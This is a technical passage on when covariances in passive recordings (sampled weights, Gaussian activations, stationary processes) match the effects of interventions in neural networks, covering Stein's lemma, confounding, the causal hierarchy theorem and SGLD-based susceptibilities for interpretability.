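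$$\langle w^2\rangle_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n\beta\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The linear prediction requires the covariance of $w^2$ with $\Delta L$. The variance of $w^2$ is twice the square of its mean, so the covariance is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{(n\beta\lambda)^2}$. Multiplying by $-n\beta$ gives a slope of $-1/(n\beta\lambda)$, and the predicted average is $(1-\varepsilon)/(n\beta\lambda)$.

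| Share of new texts, $\varepsilon$ | True average of $w^2$, relative to the start | Prediction from the covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |

The covariance's prediction is off by about 1% when a tenth of the data is replaced. When all of it is replaced, the covariance predicts that the weight stays at zero, but the average of $w^2$ only halves.

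The error also depends on how the new texts change the loss. Suppose they add a term linear in the weight, $\Delta L = aw$. The loss keeps its curvature and its minimum moves to $-\varepsilon a/\lambda$. The average of $w$ shifts by exactly the amount the covariance predicts, for every $\varepsilon$. But the average of $w^2$ rises by $(\varepsilon a/\lambda)^2$, even though the covariance of $w^2$ with $aw$ is zero. A susceptibility of zero therefore rules out only an effect proportional to $\varepsilon$.

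Multiplying the loss by $1+\varepsilon$ has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $1+\varepsilon$, so the example with steeper texts is also an example of cooling. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2026) treats this intervention in general. As $\beta$ rises, the average total loss $nL$ falls at a rate equal to the variance of $nL$. (Plummer's proposition has the opposite sign, which must be a slip, since it would make the average loss rise as the system cools.) Physicists use the same relation to obtain a material's specific heat from fluctuations in its energy.

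With many weights, the covariance depends most on the directions in which the loss is flattest. Elliott and Murfet show that near a minimum with curvatures $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L) \approx \frac{1}{n\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial \Delta L}{\partial w_i}.$$

A direction with curvature 1 counts a hundred times as much as one with curvature 100 and the same gradients, because the sampled weights spread much further along it. The sum, with its sign reversed, is the classical influence function, which requires inverting the matrix of curvatures. That inverse usually doesn't exist for neural networks, because they have some directions with no curvature. The covariance is still well defined, which is one reason to prefer it.

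The samples can support a larger change than their covariance can. Dividing the numerator and denominator of $\langle\phi\rangle_\varepsilon$ by $Z$ gives

$$\langle\phi\rangle_\varepsilon = \frac{\langle\phi\, e^{-n\beta\varepsilon\Delta L}\rangle}{\langle e^{-n\beta\varepsilon\Delta L}\rangle},$$

where both averages are over the original distribution. This is exact for every $\varepsilon$, and in the example it gives the correct factor of one half at $\varepsilon=1$. The difficulty is that the exponential puts most of the emphasis on a few samples. With one weight and $\varepsilon = 1$, the effective number of samples falls by only 13%. With a hundred independent weights of this kind, it falls by 13% a hundred times over, and a million samples are worth about half of one.

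### Covariances on a magnetic lattice

Elliott and Murfet illustrate the theorem with the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Each site of a square grid holds a spin, +1 or −1, and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins are equal. The spins are close to independent when $\beta$ is small, but nearly all of them have the same value once $\beta$ exceeds a critical value of about 0.44.

Their lattice has 20 rows and 20 columns. They removed all but one of the spins in a middle column, making a wall with a one-site gap, and chose a probe spin $s$ in the left half. A small magnetic field at the probe site would favour +1 there. By the same derivation as before, the total spin $M$ of a region responds to that field at the rate $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(M, s)$. They estimated the covariance for each half from 20,000 sampled configurations at each temperature, and never applied a field.

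For $\beta$ up to about 0.2, both covariances were small. Around 0.35, the covariance with the left half was more than 25 times the covariance with the right half, which made it clear which side of the wall the probe was on. Near the critical value, correlations became long enough to pass through the gap, and the ratio fell towards 1.

In a second lattice, region A filled the left half, and a horizontal wall divided the right half into B above and C below. A spin in B could affect one in C only by way of A. The researchers placed two probes in each region and sampled at $\beta = 0.44$. The covariances were roughly as follows, with ranges where several probes share an entry:

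| Probe | With region A | With region B | With region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper probe in A | 25–41 | 15 | 3 |
| Lower probe in A | 25–41 | 4 | 13 |
| Both probes in B | 11–16 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| Both probes in C | 11–16 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

The layout of the lattice is recognisable from these numbers, including which of the two probes in A is nearer to B. The researchers hope to find the same pattern in neural networks, with components as the regions and pieces of text as the probes. The lattice shows that the covariances contain information about structure when the distribution is right and sampling is easy. It doesn't test the theorem, since no one compared the covariances with the effect of a real field.

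Above the critical value in the first lattice, both measured covariances fell close to zero, although the true covariances are large there. If the order were perfect, the probe and the 200 spins of the left half would be all up or all down, each with probability one half, and the covariance would be 200. But the sampler moves from one configuration to the next, and once it had reached one phase, such as nearly all spins up, it stayed there. Almost nothing varies within a single phase, so the samples missed most of the covariance.

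That near-zero value is about right if the intervention leaves the lattice in the phase where it started, but badly wrong if the lattice has time to move between the two phases, because even a weak field makes one of them more likely. Elliott and Murfet point out that the situation is similar for neural networks, where researchers sample weights around one trained network rather than all the weights with low loss. The resulting covariance describes only how that neighbourhood adjusts to new data.

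### Stein's lemma for Gaussian activations

Let $h$ be a vector of activations that follows a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $f(h)$ be an output that depends on nothing else. Stein's lemma states that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, f(h)) = \Sigma\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(h)].$$

For a single activation with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the proof is one integration by parts. The Gaussian density satisfies $p'(h) = -(h-\mu)\,p(h)/\sigma^2$, so

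$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (h-\mu)\,f(h)\,p(h)\,dh = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,f(h))}{\sigma^2}.$$

The average slope $\mathbb{E}[f']$ measures the response to adding the same small number $\delta$ to $h$ on every input, which changes the average output by about $\delta\,\mathbb{E}[f']$. This is steering at very low strength, with the effect averaged over inputs.

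If $f = h^3$ and $h$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance is $\mathbb{E}[h^4] = 3$ and the average slope is $\mathbb{E}[3h^2] = 3$, as the lemma requires. Steering by $\delta$ changes the average output by exactly $3\delta + \delta^3$, compared with a prediction of $3\delta$. The actual change is 0.301 against a predicted 0.3 for $\delta = 0.1$, but 14 against a predicted 6 for $\delta = 2$.

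The lemma doesn't guarantee that either the covariance or the gradient accurately estimates the effect of ablation on a single input. Changing $h$ from 2 to 0 changes $f$ by 8. The covariance estimate is $3 \times 2 = 6$, while attribution patching uses the gradient at $h=2$, which is 12, and gives 24. On an input with $h = 0.5$, the true change is 0.125, and the gradient estimate of 0.375 is closer than the covariance estimate of 1.5. Zero-ablating $h$ on every input leaves the average output unchanged at 0.

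The Gaussian assumption is essential. If $h$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, its mean and variance are still 0 and 1, but the covariance of $h$ with $h^3$ is 1 and the average slope of $h^3$ is still 3. On those two values $h^3$ equals $h$, so no recording could distinguish the cubic from a straight line.

With several activations, the covariances also have to be multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1}$. Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the output is just $h_1$. The covariance of $h_2$ with the output is 0.8, although changing $h_2$ has no effect. Multiplying the covariances $(1, 0.8)$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the correct responses, $(1, 0)$, but this works only if $h_1$ was recorded. In a transformer, a logit depends on many activations that all vary with the prompt, so an activation recorded across prompts will rarely meet the lemma's conditions, even if its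 distribution looks Gaussian.

### Why a different intervention needs a different covariance

The two results are the same calculation. Suppose an intervention changes the probability density of a system's states smoothly from $p$ to $p_\varepsilon$. Then

$$\left.\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\phi,\; \left.\frac{\partial \ln p_\varepsilon}{\partial\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}\right).$$

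So the covariance must be between the observable and the rate at which the intervention changes each state's log-probability. For a change in the data, that rate is $-n\beta\,\Delta L$ plus a constant. For a small amount added to a Gaussian activation, it is $(h-\mu)/\sigma^2$.

For a slight ablation, the response equals a different covariance. Suppose $h$ is standard normal and we shrink it towards zero on every input, replacing it with $(1-\varepsilon)h$. The response is $-\mathrm{Cov}(h^2, f)$, which depends on the output's covariance with $h^2$ rather than with $h$. For $f = h^2$, the covariance with $h$ is 0, so adding a small constant to $h$ has no first-order effect on the average output. The covariance with $h^2$ is 2, so shrinking $h$ lowers the average output at a rate of 2. A zero correlation between an activation and the output therefore does not show that ablating the activation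 would be harmless.

Complete ablation is the case $\varepsilon = 1$. It lowers the average of $h^2$ by 1, whereas the linear approximation predicts a decrease of 2. It also puts all the probability on a single point, so the new distribution has no density and there is no small parameter to differentiate with respect to. Neither theorem therefore covers ablation, whatever the network.

### Noise added by design

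Researchers who can't rely on natural activations being Gaussian can add noise that is. Let $y$ be an activation with any distribution, and add a Gaussian random number $\xi$ with variance $\alpha^2$, drawn independently of everything else. For any smooth $f$,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\xi, f(y+\xi))}{\alpha^2} = \mathbb{E}[f'(y+\xi)].$$

A random number generator produced $\xi$, so no other quantity can drive both $\xi$ and the output. A researcher who adds the noise is running a randomised experiment with very small perturbations. This can still take fewer runs than ablation, because one set of noisy runs covers many units. If the network produces such noise in normal operation, the researcher only needs to record it.

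*Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) studies networks that can't operate without noise. Each unit compares its input with two random numbers and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is below the input, and 0 otherwise. The network runs 64 times on each input and averages the results. Backpropagation, the standard training method, computes gradients by passing the error backwards through the weight matrices. Ikemoto wanted to train these networks by recovering the same gradients from recordings of forward runs instead.

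Most of the method doesn't depend on Stein's lemma, because outputs of 0 and 1 aren't Gaussian. It uses the fact that the input $d_j$ to a unit in the next layer is a weighted sum of the outputs $z_i$ of the previous one. If the noise in different units is independent, then with the network's input held fixed,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d_j, z_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)} = W_{ji},$$

which is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$. For hidden layers, the estimated weights had a correlation of at least 0.999 with the true ones. Ikemoto combined them with estimates of each unit's slope and compared the resulting updates with exact gradients. In an untrained network the cosine similarity was at least 0.998, and after 300 rounds of training it was between 0.89 and 0.99. On the task of learning $\sin(x)$, the final error was 0.00056, compared with 0.00057 for backpropagation.

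A simpler rule correlates each unit's output directly with the loss. It did much worse, with an error of 0.035. In the trained network, its updates to the hidden layers had a cosine similarity as low as 0.19 with the true gradient. Many units fluctuate at the same time and their effects on the loss interact, which a regression on one unit doesn't account for. Taking more samples doesn't help. When Ikemoto pooled the covariance over all inputs instead of computing it separately for each one, the error rose to 0.42. Pooling mixes the effect of the noise with everything else that differs between inputs. Correlations across prompts, the most common passive measurement in interpretability, are also pooled over inputs.

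Stein's lemma comes in at the output. For a squared loss $L = (y-t)^2$, where $y$ is the network's output and $t$ the target, Ikemoto derives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[y]-t\right) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(y-\mathbb{E}[y])^3]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

The first term is the desired gradient. The second is a bias that vanishes if $y$ varies symmetrically, as a Gaussian does. In these networks it doesn't vanish, and near the end of training the typical bias (0.062) was larger than the typical gradient (0.049). Training with the uncorrected covariance ended with an error of 0.0241, and subtracting the bias reduced the error to 0.00057. Another method, adding symmetric random noise to the output and taking the covariance of the loss with that noise, gave an error of 0.00090. When the added noise is Gaussian, this method is a direct use of Stein's lemma and works for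 any smooth loss, whereas the subtraction is exact only for a squared loss. The noise method estimates the slope averaged over the noise, not the slope at the average output.

Ikemoto also deliberately violated the independence assumption. When the units of a layer shared 90% of their noise variance, the correlation between estimated and true weights fell to 0.50, and the final error was 0.023, compared with 0.0013 for backpropagation. Regressing on all the layer's units together, which is equivalent to multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$, reduced the error to 0.0018. In deeper networks, even noise that is independent where it enters becomes correlated a few layers later, because noise from early layers reaches many later units at once. On images of handwritten digits, the lowest cosine similarity in any hidden layer fell from 0.80 with two hidden layers to 0.38 with four.

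### Systems without a Boltzmann distribution

Many systems settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation that isn't a Boltzmann distribution with a known energy. Baldovin, Cecconi and Vulpiani (2020), in *Understanding causation via correlations and linear response theory*, give a relation that covers a large class of them. The system has to be a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and fresh noise. It also needs a stationary distribution $p_s$, one that stays the same as the system runs, with a smooth density that is never zero. If someone nudges variable $x_j$ at time 0, the average of $x_k$ at time $t$ responds at the rate

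$$R_{kj}(t) = -\left\langle x_k(t)\;\frac{\partial \ln p_s}{\partial x_j}\bigg|_{x(0)}\right\rangle.$$

The proof treats the nudge as a shift of the starting distribution, as in Stein's lemma, and then lets the system run as usual. It doesn't require detailed balance, the property that every transition happens as often as its reverse, so the relation holds for systems out of equilibrium. However, using the relation requires the density $p_s$, which is hard to estimate for a system with many variables.

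If the dynamics are linear, with $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + \text{noise}$, the responses can be computed without estimating the density. The matrix of responses is $C_t C_0^{-1}$, where $C_t$ contains the covariances between the variables at time $t$ and at time 0. In one example from Baldovin and colleagues, a variable $x$ drives both $y$ and $z$, which have no effect on each other. With every nonzero coefficient equal to 0.5 and noise of variance 1, the correlation between $y$ and the next value of $z$ is 0.29. The formula still gives a response of zero for $z$ to $y$, because multiplying by $C_0^{-1}$ removes the part that $x$ explains. If $x$ is not recorded, the same formula applied to $y$ and $z$ alone gives a response of 0.08. Baldovin and colleagues tried to correct this kind of failure by including past values of $y$ and $z$, but the estimate did not improve.

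The linear formula can still be useful when the dynamics are mildly nonlinear. Chibbaro, Furtlehner and colleagues (2025), in *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data*, compared it with real perturbations of three coupled particles. Agreement was excellent at moderate nonlinearity, and when the nonlinearity was about two and a half times as strong, the formula still gave a meaningful picture of which particle affected which. But these results required about a million simulated trajectories. With ten thousand, even the general shape of the response was unclear.

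On the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos, the linear formula did poorly. Chibbaro and colleagues got much better results by fitting equations to recorded data and then perturbing the fitted equations. One method, which selects terms from a list of candidates, matched the true responses for most of the time range. The list included every term in the true equations, so this was a favourable test. The approach makes sense for systems like the climate, which no one can perturb at will. For a neural network, the exact equations are already available, so the reason to use a covariance is that it may require less computation.

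### Conditions for the substitution

Each of the exact results above depends on four conditions.

1. **The distribution is known.** The weights must follow $e^{-n\beta L}$, the activations or the added noise must be Gaussian, or someone must know the stationary density. Ordinary training guarantees none of these. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026), for example, analyses linear regression and finds that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, leaves equilibrium as the model's complexity crosses the threshold for fitting its training data exactly.

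2. **The intervention matches the covariance.** A covariance with $\Delta L$ predicts the effect of changing the data, and a covariance with a Gaussian activation predicts the effect of adding a constant to it. Shrinking that activation requires its square. If other variables also affect the output, they have to be independent of the measured one or included in the calculation.

3. **The change is small.** For a data mixture, the quantity to check is $\varepsilon n\beta$ times the standard deviation of $\Delta L$, which should be well below 1. In the one-weight example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is 0.07. For steering, $\delta$ should be small compared with the distance over which the slope of the output changes. A practical test is to carry out the intervention at two strengths and see whether halving the strength halves the effect.

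4. **The samples represent the distribution.** There must be enough of them, and they must reach every region that matters to the intervention in question, which the trapped lattice sampler did not. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, prove that susceptibilities estimated from a finite dataset converge to the true ones as $n\beta$ grows and $\beta$ shrinks. Their proof assumes exact samples from the distribution. In practice researchers sample a network's weights with approximate methods such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes noisy gradient steps, and the proof doesn't cover the bias that this adds.

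## What passive data cannot determine

When a covariance does not meet the conditions for equaling a response, two networks can produce identical recordings and still respond differently to the same ablation. This can happen with as few as two units.

### Two units with a common cause

Suppose a network computes two activations from its input, $a = x$ and $b = x + e$, where $e$ is some minor feature of the input that is independent of $x$. The output is $y = 2b$. If $x$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $e$ has a standard deviation of $s$, the correlation between $a$ and $y$ is

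$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}},$$

which is 0.995 for $s = 0.1$. But the output doesn't depend on $a$, so ablating $a$ changes nothing.

Regressing $y$ on both units gives the right answer. A fitted output $\alpha a + \beta b$ equals $(\alpha+\beta)x + \beta e$, and the true output is $2x + 2e$. The variation in $e$ gives $\beta = 2$, and the variation in $x$ then gives $\alpha = 0$.

If $e$ is always 0, the two units are equal on every input and the regression determines only the sum $\alpha+\beta = 2$. All of these networks then produce the same recordings:

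| How the network computes $y$ | Effect on $y$ of setting $a$ to 0 |
|---|---|
| $2b$ | None |
| $a + b$ | Falls by $x$, half of its value |
| $2a$ | Falls by $2x$, to zero |
| $1002b - 1000a$ | Rises by $1000x$ |

So the recordings put no limit on how large the effect of ablating $a$ could be.

A very small $e$ is nearly as bad. Suppose the rest of the network adds an unrelated contribution to $y$ with a standard deviation of 1. With $n$ prompts, the standard error of $\alpha$ is then about $1/(s\sqrt{n})$. If $s = 0.1$, 10,000 prompts give a standard error of 0.1, but if $s = 0.001$, the same precision takes 100 million prompts.

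### Confounding, adjustment and overlap

In this example $x$ is a confounder, because it drives $a$ and also drives $y$ through $b$. If we draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, the path $a \leftarrow x \rightarrow b \rightarrow y$ links $a$ to $y$ but begins with an arrow into $a$. Pearl calls such a path a back-door path.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, describe the problem in medical models that take an image and text. Given a chest X-ray with clear signs of pneumonia and the text "no cough reported", such a model may answer that there is no pneumonia. Ranking attention heads by their activity on these prompts can be misleading, because an ambiguous image may both activate a head and change the answer. The researchers therefore patched in activations from matched prompts without the misleading text, and suppressed heads one at a time. Fewer than 1% of heads strongly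 affected the error but had little effect on ordinary answers.

Back-door adjustment tries to remove confounding without an intervention. The researcher chooses covariates $z$ that block every back-door path, compares only records with the same $z$, and averages the results:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(a := a')] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[y \mid a = a', z]\,p(z).$$

*Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (2026) gives two conditions for this. The covariates must account for all the confounding, and every value $a'$ of interest must have a nonzero probability at each value of $z$, which is known as overlap or positivity.

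Adjusting for $x$ would block the path in the two-unit network, but it violates overlap. Predicting the effect of setting $a$ to 0 on inputs with $x = 3$ requires records with $x = 3$ and $a = 0$, and there are none. Adjusting for $b$ also blocks the path, and $a$ still varies at a given $b$ as long as $e$ does. Among records with $b = 3$, the output is 6 whatever the value of $a$, so the formula correctly gives no effect. If $e$ is always 0, $b$ determines $a$ and this adjustment fails too.

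Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they try to separate the effect of an operation from the effect of the anaesthesia that always comes with it. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) likewise solves it by adjusting for other variables that block the same path.

In a trained network, overlap often fails because the activations are deterministic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a network as a causal model in which only the choice of input is random, so the whole input determines each activation. The full residual stream entering a layer likewise determines the activation of each head in that layer. For the same reason, the confounders that Zhu and colleagues call unobserved in their example are not really hidden. The ambiguity is in the image, which can be recorded, but adjusting for the whole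 image leaves no variation in the head's activation.

Adjusting for less restores some variation but may leave out a confounder. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) describe this trade-off for observational studies in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. They prove that a strict form of overlap limits how far the covariates' averages can differ between treated and untreated groups, and that the limits tighten as the number of covariates grows. This is a serious problem for adjusting on activations, because a language model layer has thousands of dimensions.

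A related problem arises when researchers estimate the effect of a property of a text, such as its wording, and adjust for a learned representation of the whole document. The representation may encode the property itself, which makes documents with and without it separable and can bias the estimate. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) reduced this bias in simulations by masking the words that define the property before computing the representation. There is no obvious equivalent inside a network, where the upstream activations that determine a head's value may also carry the confounder.

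### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that no statistic computed from passive data can avoid these failures in general. They describe a system by a structural causal model, which consists of a function that computes each variable from others and from background variables, plus a probability distribution over the background variables. For every such model, there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. In some models, the results of interventions do determine counterfactuals, but a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. Together, these results are called the causal hierarchy theorem.

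In one of their examples, half of all patients receive a treatment, and recovery is statistically independent of it. The same data could come from a treatment that does nothing or from one that would help some patients who don't receive it. In the second case, each patient has two hidden coin flips and receives the treatment exactly when they match. Patients recover if the first coin is heads. They would also recover if treated when the first coin is tails and the second is heads, but this never happens naturally because those coins don't match. Treating everyone would therefore raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters. The extra rule resembles a dormant backup head, since only an intervention can activate it.

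Collecting more passive data doesn't supply the missing information about interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of $n$ variables in which the amount of missing information grows in proportion to $n^2$, even with unlimited observations.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible under the theorem, because additional assumptions can rule out the rival models, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also explains. The regression on $a$ and $b$ relied on one such assumption, that the output is linear. Suppose the network also adds $1000\max(0, |a-b|-1)$ to the output. With $s = 0.1$, this term is active only when the units differ by more than ten standard deviations, so no realistic sample would include a case. But zero-ablating $a$ on an input with $b = 3$ would raise the output by 2,000, where the regression predicts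 no change.

### Certifying that rival models agree

When several candidate models fit the recordings, a researcher can use interventions to eliminate some of them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop. The researcher starts with every candidate that fits the recordings, carries out an intervention for which some candidates predict different results, and discards those that were wrong. This continues until the remaining candidates predict the same result for every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost. If the true system was among the original candidates, all of these predictions must be correct, including those for interventions that no one carried out.

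Passive data can't guarantee that a model will correctly predict the effects of interventions. If two candidate models both fit the recordings but make different predictions for 40% of interventions, any model a researcher picks must differ from at least one of them on at least 20% of interventions.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on images of three handwritten digits. One digit is a pointer. If it is below 5, it selects the left-hand digit; otherwise, it selects the right-hand digit. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the observed images, small digits are greenish and large ones reddish, so a network can get the label right from either shape or colour. Ordinary image classifiers trained on up to 60,000 such images (the case $e = 0$) made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when a single digit was edited, they disagreed with the shape-based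 label 26% of the time, as often as a rule based only on colour would. When one digit in ten had a random colour, so that shape and colour varied separately, the error on edited images fell to 3% with enough data.

They then audited 18 networks in which one internal unit represented each digit, without knowing how much each unit depended on shape and how much on colour. For the 15 networks that their candidate descriptions were designed to cover, certifying the response to recolouring by up to half of the colour scale took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. The true description was among the candidates for 96% of images, and for those images all 1,728 runs of the procedure across different settings ended in a correct certificate. For the other images, 12% of certificates were wrong.

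The other three networks sent the pointer's information along a separate route, so setting the pointer unit had no effect, as with $a$ in the two-unit example. Every candidate wrongly gave this unit an effect. Because the candidates agreed about the unit, testing it would not have helped the procedure distinguish between them. When the permitted interventions included setting this unit and the cost limit was higher, 97% of runs ended in a false certificate. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates.

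Finding rare errors can take many random checks of this kind. It takes about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of catching a model that is wrong on 1% of interventions. The certification procedure can take exponentially long in the worst case. These networks were also unusually convenient because each concept had its own unit.

### When the weights are known

The hierarchy theorem concerns what follows from observations alone. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that anyone who knows a system's mechanisms can compute the effect of any intervention by simulating it. Researchers with access to a network's weights are in this position, and McGrath and colleagues accordingly treat a network's computation graph as its causal graph. In the two-unit network with $e = 0$, no recording can determine whether $a$ directly affects the output, but the weights show that it doesn't, because the weight from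 $a$ to the output is zero.

This is a good reply to the claim that a network's causal structure is hidden. It doesn't make the structure cheap to explore, though. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound that Asiaee uses guarantees an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true average, with 95% confidence, after

$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

tests. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 738 tests per component. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each one takes about 106,000. Finding backups may require ablating heads in pairs, and testing all 10,296 pairs takes 7.6 million. A method that adapts to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments, but the number of combinations still grows quickly.

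The other difficulty is deciding which variables to ask about. Intervening on a single neuron shows that it is causally connected to the neurons downstream, but *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that this only reproduces the known architecture. Researchers usually have higher-level questions, such as whether the network computes the state before the capital. They then have to choose which activations count as "the state", since the weights are unlabeled.

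*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a network matches a proposed algorithm can depend on which transformations of its activations are allowed. The methods it examines transform the activations into new coordinates, with a separate block for each of the algorithm's variables. The researcher swaps one block between two inputs, transforms back, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. If any invertible function is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, language models with random, untrained weights matched an algorithm for the name-completion task ("Mary and John went to the store") with 100% accuracy. Restricting the transformation to linear functions avoids this result but requires assuming that the network encodes the relevant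 concepts linearly.

Passive data cannot settle the choice either. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the hierarchy theorem to high-level variables, so a high-level description can match everything the network does on ordinary inputs and still mispredict the effects of interventions.

### Assumptions in ten interpretability papers

Because no recording can confirm these assumptions, readers need to know which ones a causal claim depends on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state them. An identification assumption is a condition under which the evidence supports the causal conclusion. For activation patching, one is that the patch doesn't open a dormant pathway. A researcher needs this assumption to conclude that the patch's effect shows how the network normally works, but not to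 report the effect on the output. A researcher who relies on correlations needs assumptions even to claim that there is an effect.

One person coded ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing along four dimensions:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly and 8 implicitly, none with a stated basis for identification |
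| Does the main text state identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
| Does the paper test whether its claim could be false? | 0 fully, 3 with a partial sensitivity analysis, 7 not at all |
| Does a success measure, such as the size of an ablation effect, stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The two papers that separated success measures from assumptions were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the sample by hand, so the counts don't measure how common the problem is across the field.

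In a follow-up with 30 papers and two coders, Lin and Liu again found no dedicated section on assumptions. This adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not show a section in the main text. The coders agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how fully each one disclosed its assumptions. Either 19 or 26 papers used a success measure in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

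## Sampling the weights around a trained model

Correlations between recorded activations rarely meet the conditions that would guarantee an exact match with the effects of intervening. Sampled weights should meet them more easily, because researchers choose the distribution to sample from. If the samples follow a Boltzmann distribution, the fluctuation–dissipation theorem guarantees that their covariances equal the susceptibility, which is the response to a small change in the training data. In practice, researchers sample a modified distribution with an approximate method, and they have mostly compared the results with interventions other than a small change in the training data.

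### The local posterior

No one can sample from all the sets of weights that give a transformer a low loss. In *Structural Inference*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, the researchers therefore stayed near the trained weights $w^*$ by sampling from the local posterior

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\},$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on a sample of the training data. The first term favours weights with a low loss, as in an ordinary Boltzmann distribution. The second acts like a spring of strength $\gamma$ that pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. For a transformer with 3 million weights, they set $n\beta$ to 30 and $\gamma$ to 300.

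The theorem still holds for this distribution, because the spring doesn't depend on the data. But it now predicts how the weights would respond when held by a spring, which ordinary training doesn't have. Near a minimum, the variance of the weights in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ is $1/(n\beta\lambda + \gamma)$. With these settings, the spring restricts the weights more than the loss does wherever the curvature is below 10. If new texts push the weights along a direction with curvature 1, the spring reduces the shift to one eleventh of what it would otherwise be. A susceptibility can therefore understate how far retraining would move the weights along flat directions.

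### Drawing the samples

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) starts at $w^*$ and repeats one step many times. Elliott and Murfet write it as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla\!\left(n\beta L_n(w_t) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert^2\right) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\zeta_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\zeta_t$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Each step goes slightly downhill and adds noise, so the weights keep wandering around $w^*$ instead of settling. The gradient comes from a small random batch of text, which saves computation but adds some noise of its own.

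The sampled weights would follow the local posterior if the gradients were exact and the steps infinitely small, but steps of a realistic size spread the samples too widely. *Structural Inference* uses a step size of 0.001. In a direction where the loss is flat and only the spring acts, each step of this size shrinks the deviation from $w^*$ by 15% and adds noise with a variance of 0.001. The variance of the samples settles at 0.0036, which is 8% above the correct value of 0.0033. In a direction with a curvature of 57, the variance would be about twice its correct value, and above a curvature of about 123 the deviations would grow without limit. Smaller steps reduce this error, but they also make successive samples more alike, so the sampler has to run longer.

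### From samples to a susceptibility

To study one attention head, the researchers let only that head's weights vary and hold the rest at their trained values. The observable $\phi$ is the resulting rise in average loss, $L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)$. They also run a second sampler in which every weight varies. If $\langle\cdot\rangle_C$ is an average over the head's samples and $\langle\cdot\rangle_{\text{all}}$ an average over the others, the estimate is

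$$\hat\chi = -\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle_C + \langle\phi\rangle_C\,\langle\Delta L\rangle_{\text{all}}.$$

For a whole dataset, $\Delta L$ is the difference between the loss on a mixture containing 10% new text and the loss on the original data. For a single token $y$ after a context $x$, it is $\ell_{xy} - L_n$, where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. The resulting per-token susceptibility describes the response to giving that continuation slightly more weight in training.

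The estimate combines averages from two samplers, so it isn't quite a covariance. Rearranging it gives

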